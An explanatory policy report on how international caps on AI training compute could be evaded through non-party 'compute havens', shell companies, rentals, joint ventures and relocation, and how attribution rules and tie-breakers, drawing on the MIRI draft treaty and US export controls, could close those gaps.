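# Compute havens: how AI compute caps can be escaped through countries outside the agreement, and how the gap can be closed

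## What a compute cap is and why a haven could form outside it

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) a state may hold, or on how large any one AI training run may be. "Compute" means the capacity of specialised AI chips, and also the amount of calculation those chips do. States that join the agreement are parties, and the rest are non-parties. A compute haven is a non-party where a company can place, own or rent compute that the cap does not cover. The name echoes "tax haven", and the worry is similar. The parties can follow the agreement exactly while the activity they promised to limit continues in another country.

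No international compute cap is in force, so nobody has seen a haven form under one. The evidence comes from draft treaties, existing US chip controls, and older cases such as offshore finance and ship registration.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist largely of a long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs huge amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time. Once training ends, the developer can run many copies of the model to answer requests, which is called inference. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI development and identify training as the part that uses the most compute.

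Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms because chips are physical. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy. Chips come from a handful of companies, a supplier can refuse to sell them, a regulator can count them, and a large training effort needs thousands of them in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. These properties help most when the regulator has authority over the supplier or the site, because plenty of people can ship chips elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues themselves list evasion and circumvention among the risks of governing AI through compute.

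A compute cap needs one measure for total computation and another for speed. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The usual yardstick for speed is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A cluster is a group of chips that works as one system, and its size in H100-equivalents is its capacity divided by that of one H100. Most clusters sit in a single data centre, because distant chips lose time exchanging data.

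Total and speed are linked in the obvious way:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed in actual use)

So a developer with few chips can still do a large run, slowly.

### A cap on chips and a cap on runs

A stock cap limits how many chips a state may hold, for example to one million H100-equivalents. A run cap instead limits the FLOP a developer may use in any single training run.

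A stock cap needs a rule for which chips count toward it. Suppose a party with that one-million limit has 900,000 H100-equivalents on its soil, all owned by its own companies, and one of those companies owns another 300,000 in a non-party. The party is 100,000 under its limit if chips are counted by location, but 200,000 over if they are counted by owner. Real projects already raise this question. According to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, Aleria, a company from Abu Dhabi, plans to deploy 3,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Switzerland alongside an American storage firm. Those chips would count toward Switzerland's total under a rule based on location, and toward that of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under a rule based on the company's home country.

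A cap on the size of individual training runs must also specify whom it binds, even though it doesn't require adding up compute. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and each of them must then bind people through its own law. The chips may be in one state, the developer's headquarters in a second, and the engineers who start the run in a third. Each party therefore has to say whether it forbids large runs on its territory, large runs by its companies anywhere, or both.

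A gap can also do more damage to a run cap than to a stock cap. If a haven holds chips equal to 5% of what a stock cap removed, the parties have lost 5% of the effect, which may be tolerable. A run cap is usually meant to keep a certain kind of model from existing at all, so a single run in one haven can defeat it.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The most fully drafted proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They supply treaty text, article by article, with numbers:

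| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |
| A training run | from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | advance report, approval and monitoring |
| A cluster | above 16 H100-equivalents | declared site, open to monitoring |

Before the MIRI draft, Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. It also required states to report large concentrations of advanced hardware. The MIRI draft adds a size threshold for these concentrations and specifies how fast the network links between separate machines must be for them to count as one cluster.

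Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses, but the figures are consistent with each other. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, sixteen H100s, about the largest cluster that can go undeclared, would take 7.3 days to reach the monitored range at 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the prohibited range at 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross a threshold by accident.

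By the same arithmetic, a haven could be small. On those assumptions, about 390 H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in thirty days, and they would cost roughly $12 million at the 2025 price, which is a small purchase for the industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a cluster too small to worry about when the parties sign may be large enough a few years later.

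Although the draft covers clusters in detail, it limits the size of training runs rather than the number of chips a party may hold. A party may hold any number of chips if it declares them and lets inspectors monitor their use. The closest the draft comes to limiting chip stocks is letting the coalition's governing council, which at first includes only the United States and China, restrict annual chip production.

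The draft also has no definition of "jurisdiction" among the twenty entries in its definitions article, which leaves unclear how the agreement applies where a haven would form. Each party undertakes not to permit prohibited runs by any entity "within its jurisdiction", and to ensure that all large clusters within its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. The word could cover only a party's territory, or also its companies wherever they operate. An American company that used 10^25 FLOP to train a model in a non-party country would break the agreement on the wider reading but perhaps not on the narrower one. The draft relies instead on keeping chips out of non-party countries, with a presumption against any sale to them.

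Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that under a US–China agreement without global enforcement, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025 about rival developers already working in other countries. A haven would presumably shorten these times, because companies already at the frontier could move their methods and staff there.

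### Where the politics stands

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and news up to the end of November 2026 supports this. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed four aims for the dialogue, none of which was a limit on compute: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and opening a channel for warnings about serious incidents.

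Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi called for joint work against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

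The louder calls come from the industry. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms*, reported that in July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow development of the most capable models. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the theme in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November Anthropic delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and Amodei published an outline for legislation. The legislation might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one.

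Anthropic's CEO still rejects a full pause, and one of his reasons bears directly on havens. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." People who doubt that the gap can ever be closed will take that as an argument against any cap, while people who think it can be closed will take it as an argument for bringing more states into the agreement.

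Few of these proposals are based on compute. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed common industry limits and suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one basis for them. He gave no starting figure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. An October working paper by more than two dozen researchers, described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, comes closer to a compute cap. It proposes a halt of perhaps ten years in the production of chips that can train new frontier models, during which factories could make only chips that run existing models. Drafters would then have much less trouble over where new chips end up, but training-capable chips already made would remain wherever they are.

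### What firms and hosts would gain

A haven can form only if the cap restricts training that developers want to do. The limit in the MIRI draft would do so immediately. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4×10^24 FLOP to train, four times that limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

When a cap binds, some developers in participating countries want more compute than the law allows, which makes capacity outside the agreement more valuable to them. They will pay the ordinary rent for it plus a premium for avoiding the limit, up to the point where the risk of discovery and punishment outweighs the gain. Nobody has measured that premium because there has been no cap to produce it. The New Republic makes a similar scarcity argument about American limits on data-centre construction, which it expects to restrict the supply of computing power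 and raise its price.

The two caps would create different pressures to move computing abroad. A stock cap makes chips scarce for everybody, so even a bank or a university that rents them has some reason to look abroad, and leakage would come from many small decisions. A run cap affects only the few developers who would train above the limit, and they stand to gain a model that their law-abiding competitors are not allowed to build. There would be fewer people to watch, but each would have far more to gain from moving abroad.

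Countries have their own reasons to host data centres. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* compares today's competition for them to the way small states once used favourable tax policies to attract banks and offshore finance. A large data centre can bring billions of dollars in investment, a big long-term customer for the host's electricity, and close ties to leading AI companies. Some governments also want a share of the computing. Brazil's REDATA programme, which The New Republic describes as still under debate, would reserve 10% of each centre's processing capacity for the domestic market. Gulf states hope to import American chips and build an export industry in computing power. A host that held much of the world's uncapped compute would also have influence, because the parties to the agreement would have to bargain with it.

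Becoming a haven also has drawbacks. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and people who live near them notice. A haven would also depend on chips that come almost entirely from companies in countries likely to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues use that dependence in their draft agreement, which rewards countries for joining with the right to make and hold AI chips without a hostile response. Whether a state becomes a haven depends on whether the premium customers pay for uncapped compute is worth more to it than what the member countries can withhold.

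### Where companies already build abroad

Developers have for some time been moving computing capacity out of their home states (where they are headquartered), even without a cap. Heather West, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that training can happen almost anywhere with enough power, land and a good connection, while inference has to happen fairly near users because small delays annoy them.

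Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people, has signed agreements meant to help American technology companies build data centres there, the first deal of its kind in the Caribbean. Natural gas generates nearly all of its electricity, and several undersea cables meet there. The announcement included a promise of more than 5,000 jobs, but critics soon questioned whether the islands could supply the electricity and water. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have gone to Malaysia, partly to serve neighbouring Singapore, where land and power are scarce. Chinese companies are also building data centres abroad. Range IDC has committed $5 billion to one in Batam, Indonesia, its first outside mainland China.

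The Gulf projects are much larger. The National reports plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi costing more than $30 billion. It will house Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that brings together the Emirati company G42 and American firms including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Humain, an AI company under Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, aims for more than six gigawatts by 2034. Most of this capacity is still only planned.

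Latin America offers data centres cheap land, electricity that is more than half renewable, and governments friendly to deregulation, according to The New Republic. In 2024 Google announced a data centre in Uruguay worth about $850 million, and Mexico's installed data centre capacity rose 142% between 2024 and 2026, mainly around Querétaro.

The same essay treats building data centres abroad as a partial escape from anger at home, which is widespread. New York's governor signed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres (the very largest kind) in July 2026, and the governor of Texas announced a halt in August until regulators had audited the existing ones. By 20 November voters had backed limits in 53 of 54 relevant local ballot measures, according to the Ballotpedia count in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Serving customers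 abroad gives companies further reasons to build there, such as local rules on data storage.

These cases show that large computing projects can move, that host governments want them, and that training, which a run cap limits, is the easiest part to move. They are not evidence of cap evasion, because there was no cap to evade. Local opposition also explains less of the movement than it seems to, since the Uruguayan announcement and much of the Mexican growth came before either moratorium. The cases are little guide to how much faster companies would move if a cap gave them a further reason.

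A company's home state can try to stop it from building abroad. On 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, and said he would not allow one in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). His stated aim was to keep the facilities and jobs from China. He had not yet told his own officials, and he gave no rate, date or legal basis, so this is only a threat. Ammar Alali, who runs a Saudi company that cools data centres, told The National that restrictions on American infrastructure providers abroad would be "fantastic news for us". A rule that binds only the home state's companies leaves the host country's own companies free to take the business, and under a compute cap some of that business would be the activity the parties meant to limit.

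### The ways out

A company that wanted to escape a cap would have six main routes, and could combine them:

- It builds its cluster in a non-party, which defeats a cap that counts chips by location.
- It puts the cluster in the name of a shell company, a firm with little business of its own that holds assets for someone else, which defeats a cap that looks only at the registered owner.
- It rents time on another company's chips, which defeats a cap that counts by ownership, and which the US Commerce Department tried to curb for Chinese customers with a rule of November 2026.
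- It enters a joint venture with a local partner and keeps a minority share, which defeats a cap that counts only majority holdings.
- It divides one cluster into several, each below the size that parties must declare, which defeats the threshold.
- It moves its own headquarters to a non-party, which defeats a cap that follows companies by their home state.

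## Choosing whom a cluster counts against

Most of those six routes work against one way of assigning a cluster to a state and fail against another, so the drafter's choice settles which of them stay open. An attribution basis is the rule that decides which state a cluster counts against, and there are four to choose from:

- Location: the cluster counts against the state where it stands.
- Ownership: it counts against the home state of the company that owns it.
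- Operation: it counts against the home state of the company that runs it.
- Use: it counts against the home state of the company whose work it does.

Two principles of international law support these bases, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Under the territorial principle, a state may claim authority over what happens on its soil, which covers location. Under the nationality principle, it may claim authority over its own companies even when they act abroad, which covers the other three. But even with a legal claim, a government that wants a foreign data centre to stop a job still needs the company's cooperation, some means of enforcement or an understanding with the host country. A party could therefore be held responsible for a cluster that it cannot switch off.

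### The record behind each basis

Counting a cluster against the state where it is located requires an address and a way to check it, such as a building permit, an electricity connection or a visit. The location rarely changes, and only one state can be the correct one.

The evidence of ownership is purchase invoices for the chips, company registers and the accounts of corporate groups. Drafters can define the owner loosely, as the registered owner named on the title, or strictly, as the ultimate parent at the top of the chain of ownership. A clerk can look up the registered owner, but finding the ultimate parent may mean tracing it through registers that don't publish shareholders.

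Management contracts, payrolls and control of the software that assigns jobs to chips are evidence of who operates a cluster. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it either ran the site or provided cloud services there. These can be two companies from different countries, so a treaty would have to choose between them. The better choice is probably the company that can cut off a customer, because a treaty party responsible for a cluster needs someone who can stop work on it.

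Cloud providers already hold much of the evidence needed to count compute against whoever uses it, although use sounds like the hardest basis to prove. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that every company that rents out compute has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. They think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to add up the compute a customer has consumed. Finer details, such as which data went into a model, would require access to the customer's code, but a cap doesn't depend on them. Identity is harder to establish, because a billing record proves only whose name is on the account. Companies that use their own chips have no customer to record, and Heim and colleagues argue that they should not escape oversight by calling their use internal. A treaty would have to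 make them keep the same records on their own use that they would keep on a customer's.

The MIRI draft would collect little of this. Each party must send the agreement's technical body a register of "their" large clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. The register must include location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers and the links between chips, but it does not have to list the owner, operator or customers. Yet the draft's first article depends on ownership and operation, since it lets only parties "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Anyone borrowing the text should add the ultimate parent, the operator and any customer above a set size. Updates every 90 days would be fast enough for the parent and operator, but customers can change in a week and would need quicker reporting.

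### Which route defeats which basis

The table below starts from a cluster in State A, a party to the agreement. A company from State A owns, runs and uses the cluster. Each row changes one thing. "Escapes" means that the cluster no longer counts against State A.

| Route | Location | Registered owner | Ultimate parent | Operation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the cluster in a non-party | escapes | counts | counts | counts | counts |
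| Put it in the name of a shell company | counts | escapes | counts | depends | depends |
| Rent from a non-party's company | counts | escapes | escapes | escapes | counts |
| Hold half or less of a joint venture | counts | escapes | escapes | depends | depends |
| Divide it below the reporting size | escapes | escapes | escapes | escapes | escapes |
| Move headquarters to a non-party | counts | depends | escapes | escapes | escapes |

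In the shell row, a shell company can sign an operating contract or open a customer account as easily as it can hold title. The cluster therefore also escapes the cap when it is counted by operator or by user, unless the parties trace the shell to its ultimate parent. A later section covers how they would do that.

A rented cluster escapes the ultimate-parent test because the provider is an independent foreign company. It escapes the operation test because the provider runs the machines and the customer only sends jobs to them. In a joint venture where neither partner has a majority, neither is the parent. The operation test then depends on which partner runs the site, and the use test depends on how the partners share the compute.

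Splitting a cluster into parts below the reporting size evades the cap under every rule for deciding whom a cluster counts against, because clusters that small are never assigned to anyone. The remedy is to add linked clusters together before applying the threshold.

One cell in the last row is odd because the cruder registered-owner test catches a cluster that the stricter ultimate-parent test misses. This happens if the company from A creates a new parent in a non-party but leaves the chips with the old company. The ultimate parent is then in the non-party, while the registered owner is still in A.

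Counting a cluster by its location is a weaker rule than it looks in the table. Only two routes get around it, but one is building abroad, which companies already do for ordinary reasons and can combine with any of the other routes.

US export controls have been through a similar sequence. They restrict who may receive chips rather than how many a state may hold, but officials still have to decide which state a buyer belongs to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, first controlled advanced chips by destination. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a parent test followed in November 2023. Exporters then needed a licence to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the buyer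 was elsewhere.

In January 2025 the government moved that requirement into a larger rule, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the larger rule's new requirements. Exporters could no longer tell whether the parent test applied. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports that for about a year, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips at home could in principle buy them through a subsidiary in a country like Malaysia. BIS ended the uncertainty on 31 May 2026 by confirming the parent test. Tom's Hardware repeats an estimate that "hundreds of thousands" went through in the meantime, which came from a single unnamed source of the South China Morning Post. It isn't clear whether the source meant chips or servers, which hold several chips each, so the estimate is at most evidence that the gap was large.

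Companies from the restricted countries could still rent computing capacity. BIS had earlier advised that providing it fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added a test based on use. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere, that provides a significant volume of compute "to or for" companies from the restricted countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop circumvention through data centres in third countries.

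US officials first restricted chips by destination, then by the location of the buyer's parent company, then by use. They changed the test as buyers found ways around it, which took years. Treaty drafters would have less freedom to adapt, because every party would have to agree to each change.

### One state's ledger

Suppose State A has a stock cap of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Its companies use 900,000 at home. In a non-party they own 200,000 directly, hold 150,000 through a shell, rent 100,000 from a local operator, and run 60,000 in a joint venture that they own equally with a local partner. The table assumes that they run the shell's cluster themselves and use all of the joint venture's compute.

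| Clusters | Location | Registered majority owner | Ultimate parent | Operation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Abroad, direct | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Abroad, through a shell | 0 | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Abroad, rented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Abroad, joint venture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
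| Total | 900,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,310,000 | 1,410,000 |
| Against the cap | 100,000 under | 100,000 over | 250,000 over | 310,000 over | 410,000 over |

State A is comfortably inside its cap if only the chips on its territory count, but 41% above it if the chips its companies use in the non-party count too. Under a location count, its inspectors could truthfully report compliance while companies from A used 510,000 H100-equivalents in the non-party, over a third of their total.

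These totals would change once the treaty fixed a basis, because companies would rearrange their holdings to suit it. If the parties counted by registered owner, A could cut its total to 1,000,000 by having its companies re-register half of the chips they own directly in the name of a shell company, which would cost some legal fees. Under the operation basis, A's companies would have to hand 310,000 chips to local operators and rent them back, which is slower and leaves someone else in charge of the machines. Under the use basis, such paperwork wouldn't help, and the companies would have to give up 410,000 chips' worth of work or hide the customer.

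A count based on use alone also leaves a gap. If A's companies rented 410,000 of their chips at home to developers from a non-party, those chips would drop out of A's total and count against nobody, because a non-party has no cap. A would meet its limit exactly while supplying compute to an uncapped developer. If the chips' owner were also from a non-party, only a count based on location would include them.

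Counting by use has the advantage that drafters can exempt particular kinds of work, which no other basis allows. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, from its new test. A party that counted chips by address or owner would have to count an online retailer's recommendation servers too.

### How often the bases disagree

The ledger is invented, but real data centres often divide the same way. Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and ended with 775 in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the Gulf projects now in the news. They recorded each project's status and, when they could find it, its operator's nationality. Their results therefore compare where a project is with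 who operates it. The operator is only a stand-in for the owner, because it may be a contractor or a tenant.

| Who operates the project | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| A US company | 18% | 48% |
| A Chinese company outside China | 6% | 1% |
| Another foreign company | 12% | under 1% |
| A Chinese company in China | 2% | 4% |
| Another domestic company | 10% | 11% |
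| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

The two Chinese rows come from subtracting the figures for Chinese companies abroad from those for all Chinese companies. The first column adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

For about 49% of the value, the data centre's operator comes from a different state than the one hosting it, and for about 15% the two states are the same. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign share at 53%, but that total seems to include Chinese companies running data centres in China, which are domestic. The larger uncertainty is the 36% with no known operator, which includes some planned projects that have not announced one. Counting by location and counting by operator would give different states for about half of the value if local companies run all of those projects, and for about 85% if foreign companies do.

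The study does not include the same comparison for ownership. Its nearest figure is that 537 of the 775 projects involved a foreign government or company, but this overstates foreign ownership because it counts roles such as supplying hardware. Investment value is also a rough stand-in for compute, since it includes land and construction, whose cost varies between countries.

American companies run fewer than a fifth of these projects, but they run the big ones, which make up almost half of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, their share of the value is 56%. Counting clusters by location would therefore be least accurate for the large AI facilities that a cap targets. A drafter could accept the error if foreign operators mostly ran small sites.

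Richardson and colleagues also work out what this means for the United States as a whole. They start from an estimate that 54% of the world's compute stands on American soil, then add American companies' 48% share of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The United States would be responsible for 54% of the world's compute if clusters were counted by location and about 76% if they were counted by operator. The 76% is rough, and probably too high if the dataset is missing many Chinese data centres, but any negotiation over stock caps would still have to deal with a gap of this size. American negotiators would have reason to ask for counting by location or for a much larger cap, and most other governments would have reason to ask for counting by operator.

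If the United States joined an agreement that counted clusters by operator, the cap would cover the clusters American companies run in non-parties. In the same data, the other 52% of the value outside the United States has no known American operator. Richardson and colleagues found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Counting clusters like those against the operator's home state helps only if that state joins.

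### Counting a cluster if any basis applies

The simplest response to the escapes in the table is to combine all its columns. Under this any-basis rule, a cluster counts against a party if it is located there, or if a company from that party owns, runs or uses it. State A's total is then 1,410,000, the same as when counting by use alone, but renting out chips at home no longer lowers it because those chips are still in A. Building abroad, using shell companies, renting and forming joint ventures all stop working, even in combination, as long as the parties can identify the real customer. Dividing clusters still works, as does moving both the headquarters and the chips to a non-party.

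The US export rules now come close to this. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a law-firm briefing, sets out the three tests. A supplier needs a licence if the chips are going to one of roughly 45 countries, to a company anywhere whose ultimate parent is restricted, or to a data centre that sells a significant volume of compute to such a company. The newest part of the rules was less than two weeks old at the end of November 2026, so it has had little testing.

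Its legal footing is also in some doubt. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law. Many of a treaty's parties can probably regulate data centres at home under existing law, but each may need to pass a new law to cover what its companies rent abroad.

Counting on any basis has two drawbacks. The first is that the same chips can count several times. Suppose a company from party B owns a cluster of 80,000 H100-equivalents in party C, a company from party D runs it, and a developer from party E rents all of it. The rule adds 80,000 to each of four national totals, using up 320,000 of the parties' combined allowance. Such overlaps would be common. If every state joined, counting by location and American operation alone would bring the national totals to about 122% of the world's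 actual compute, using the figures above (76% for the United States and 46% for everyone else). The cap would be tighter than the one the parties negotiated, and it would discourage ordinary business between members. C, for example, would have little reason to host a cluster that used up its allowance for someone else's benefit.

The other drawback is disclosure, because the parties would have to know each cluster's address, registered owner, ultimate parent, operator and customers. Under the US rule, for example, exporters are expected to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier must presume that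 the chips are for a forbidden use, the law firm Katten warns in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The checks also extend beyond the direct customer, because the rule covers firms that train models on behalf of restricted companies.

They also continue after the chips arrive. Another law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that a data centre needs a licence if it later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.

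Foreign operators accept this because they want American chips. A treaty's parties could use the same pressure, but it would be weaker against a host that already had all the chips it needed. Heim and colleagues warn that supervision through cloud providers could also make American providers less attractive abroad, including to foreign governments. Customers who disliked the providers' questions would move to local operators who didn't ask them.

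### Rules for breaking ties

How much double counting matters depends on the kind of cap. A run cap involves no totals, so several states can forbid the same oversized run without counting anything twice. The parties can therefore apply every basis at once and need only agree on who investigates first. If the host is a party, it is the natural choice because its officials can enter the building.

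A stock cap does need a tie-breaker, so that each cluster counts against one party only. The arguments for the possible rules are quite different:

- Host first. The fact is easy to check and the host can inspect the site. But foreign companies could use up a small host's whole allowance, and the host might then turn them away or charge them for the room.
- Ultimate parent first. The home state can punish the company, and headquarters are harder to move than contracts. But inspectors have to trace the parent, and a company that does move its headquarters takes its whole holding with it.
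- Operator first. The operator can stop a job the same day and keeps the usage records. But an owner can replace its operator with a new contract, and for a large share of existing projects nobody has publicly identified one.
- User first. The count follows whoever wants the model. But a cloud data centre may have customers from fifty countries, and their shares change constantly.
- Proportional shares. Each partner's state takes its part, so State A takes 30,000 of the joint venture's 60,000 chips, and a company gains nothing by stopping at exactly half. But the half that belongs to the non-party partner drops out of the count, even if A's companies use all of it.

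BIS has already given the parent company's location priority over the chips' location in one case. The November rule added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on, but it exempts recipients whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In exchange, the government receives monthly reports, according to Katten. This suits a government that trusts its own companies more than it trusts the host country, but parties to a treaty might not trust one another's companies as much.

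For a treaty, applying the tests in sequence works better than choosing only one. The parties check the host state first, then the home states of the ultimate parent, the operator and the user, in that order, and count the cluster against the first of these that is a party. In State A's ledger, 900,000 chips count under the first test because they are in A. The 350,000 that its companies own directly or through the shell count under the second, the joint venture's 60,000 under the third, and the 100,000 rented chips under the last. A's total is again 1,410,000, so the sequence catches as much as the any-basis rule. The 80,000-chip cluster in C now counts only once, against C.

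The sequence also reduces the paperwork. A cluster in a party's territory counts against that party, so nobody needs to see a customer list to count it. Only clusters in non-parties need further tests, and most of the information about those can come from companies that a party already governs. State A can order its own companies to declare what they own, run and rent abroad. The foreign operator's records can help catch a false declaration, but the count doesn't depend on getting them.

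Whether the host or the parent should come first depends on the cap's purpose. If the aim is to limit the world's total, host first is enough, since it doesn't matter which member's allowance a cluster uses. Host first is dangerous if the aim is to keep rivals level, because American companies could fill the allowance of a friendly Gulf state, and Chinese companies could do the same elsewhere, until the limits on the two main rivals had little effect. Parent first prevents that, with the host as the second test so that chips in a party still count when their owner comes from a non-party. The State A example can't settle the choice, because all its foreign clusters are in a non-party and its total is 1,410,000 either way.

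### When the company itself moves

A company can escape all of these rules by changing its home state. Suppose one developer accounts for 300,000 of the chips in State A and all 510,000 abroad, and moves its headquarters to the non-party. By ultimate parent, by operation and by use, A's total falls to 600,000. Under the any-basis rule and both versions of the sequence, it falls to 900,000, because the 300,000 chips in A still count by location. State A goes from 410,000 over its cap to 100,000 under it, so its other companies could buy another 100,000 chips. The 510,000 chips abroad now count against no state's cap, although no chip has moved and the same engineers may be doing the same work.

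The MIRI draft requires parties to give 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. This rule would not help when a company moves its headquarters, because the move transfers no chips.

The best recent test of whether a home state can stop such a move involved a software company, not a cluster. Manus, a start-up whose AI agents do tasks such as booking travel, began in Beijing under a Chinese parent company. AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall* reports that after raising $75 million from the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved its operations to Singapore. Meta bought it in December for $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. By August the ban had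 forced Manus to cancel the sale and operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

Chinese officials claimed authority over the Manus deal on a basis outside the usual four. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *What China's blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* understood them to be asserting control over strategic technology developed in China, wherever the company later settles. Singapore, the host, raised no objection. In China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Singaporean minister Chee Hong Tat said that the home country's government decides, on national security grounds, whether a technology company may leave. If other hosts took the same view, relocation would be much less useful as an escape.

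There are reasons not to expect that. Singapore wants good relations with both China and the United States, while a state that chose to be a compute haven would earn money from the companies that moved there. China also had unusual leverage. According to AsiaOne, it barred Manus's two founders from leaving the country during the review, which many governments could not lawfully do. Even so, it acted only after the company had moved and been sold. The order also undid a sale, which is weaker evidence that a government could bring home a whole company and its foreign clusters.

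The treaty itself could deal with relocation in a few ways. The mildest is a tail, under which a company's clusters keep counting against its old home state for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after it leaves. That removes the instant gain in the example above and gives State A a strong reason to negotiate before the company goes, but it makes A answer for a company it may no longer be able to control. A stricter version would require the home state's approval before a company with large clusters could move its headquarters. The government would decide while it still had some hold over the company, but countries where companies may leave freely would need a new law, and governments could abuse the power to keep companies for unrelated reasons.

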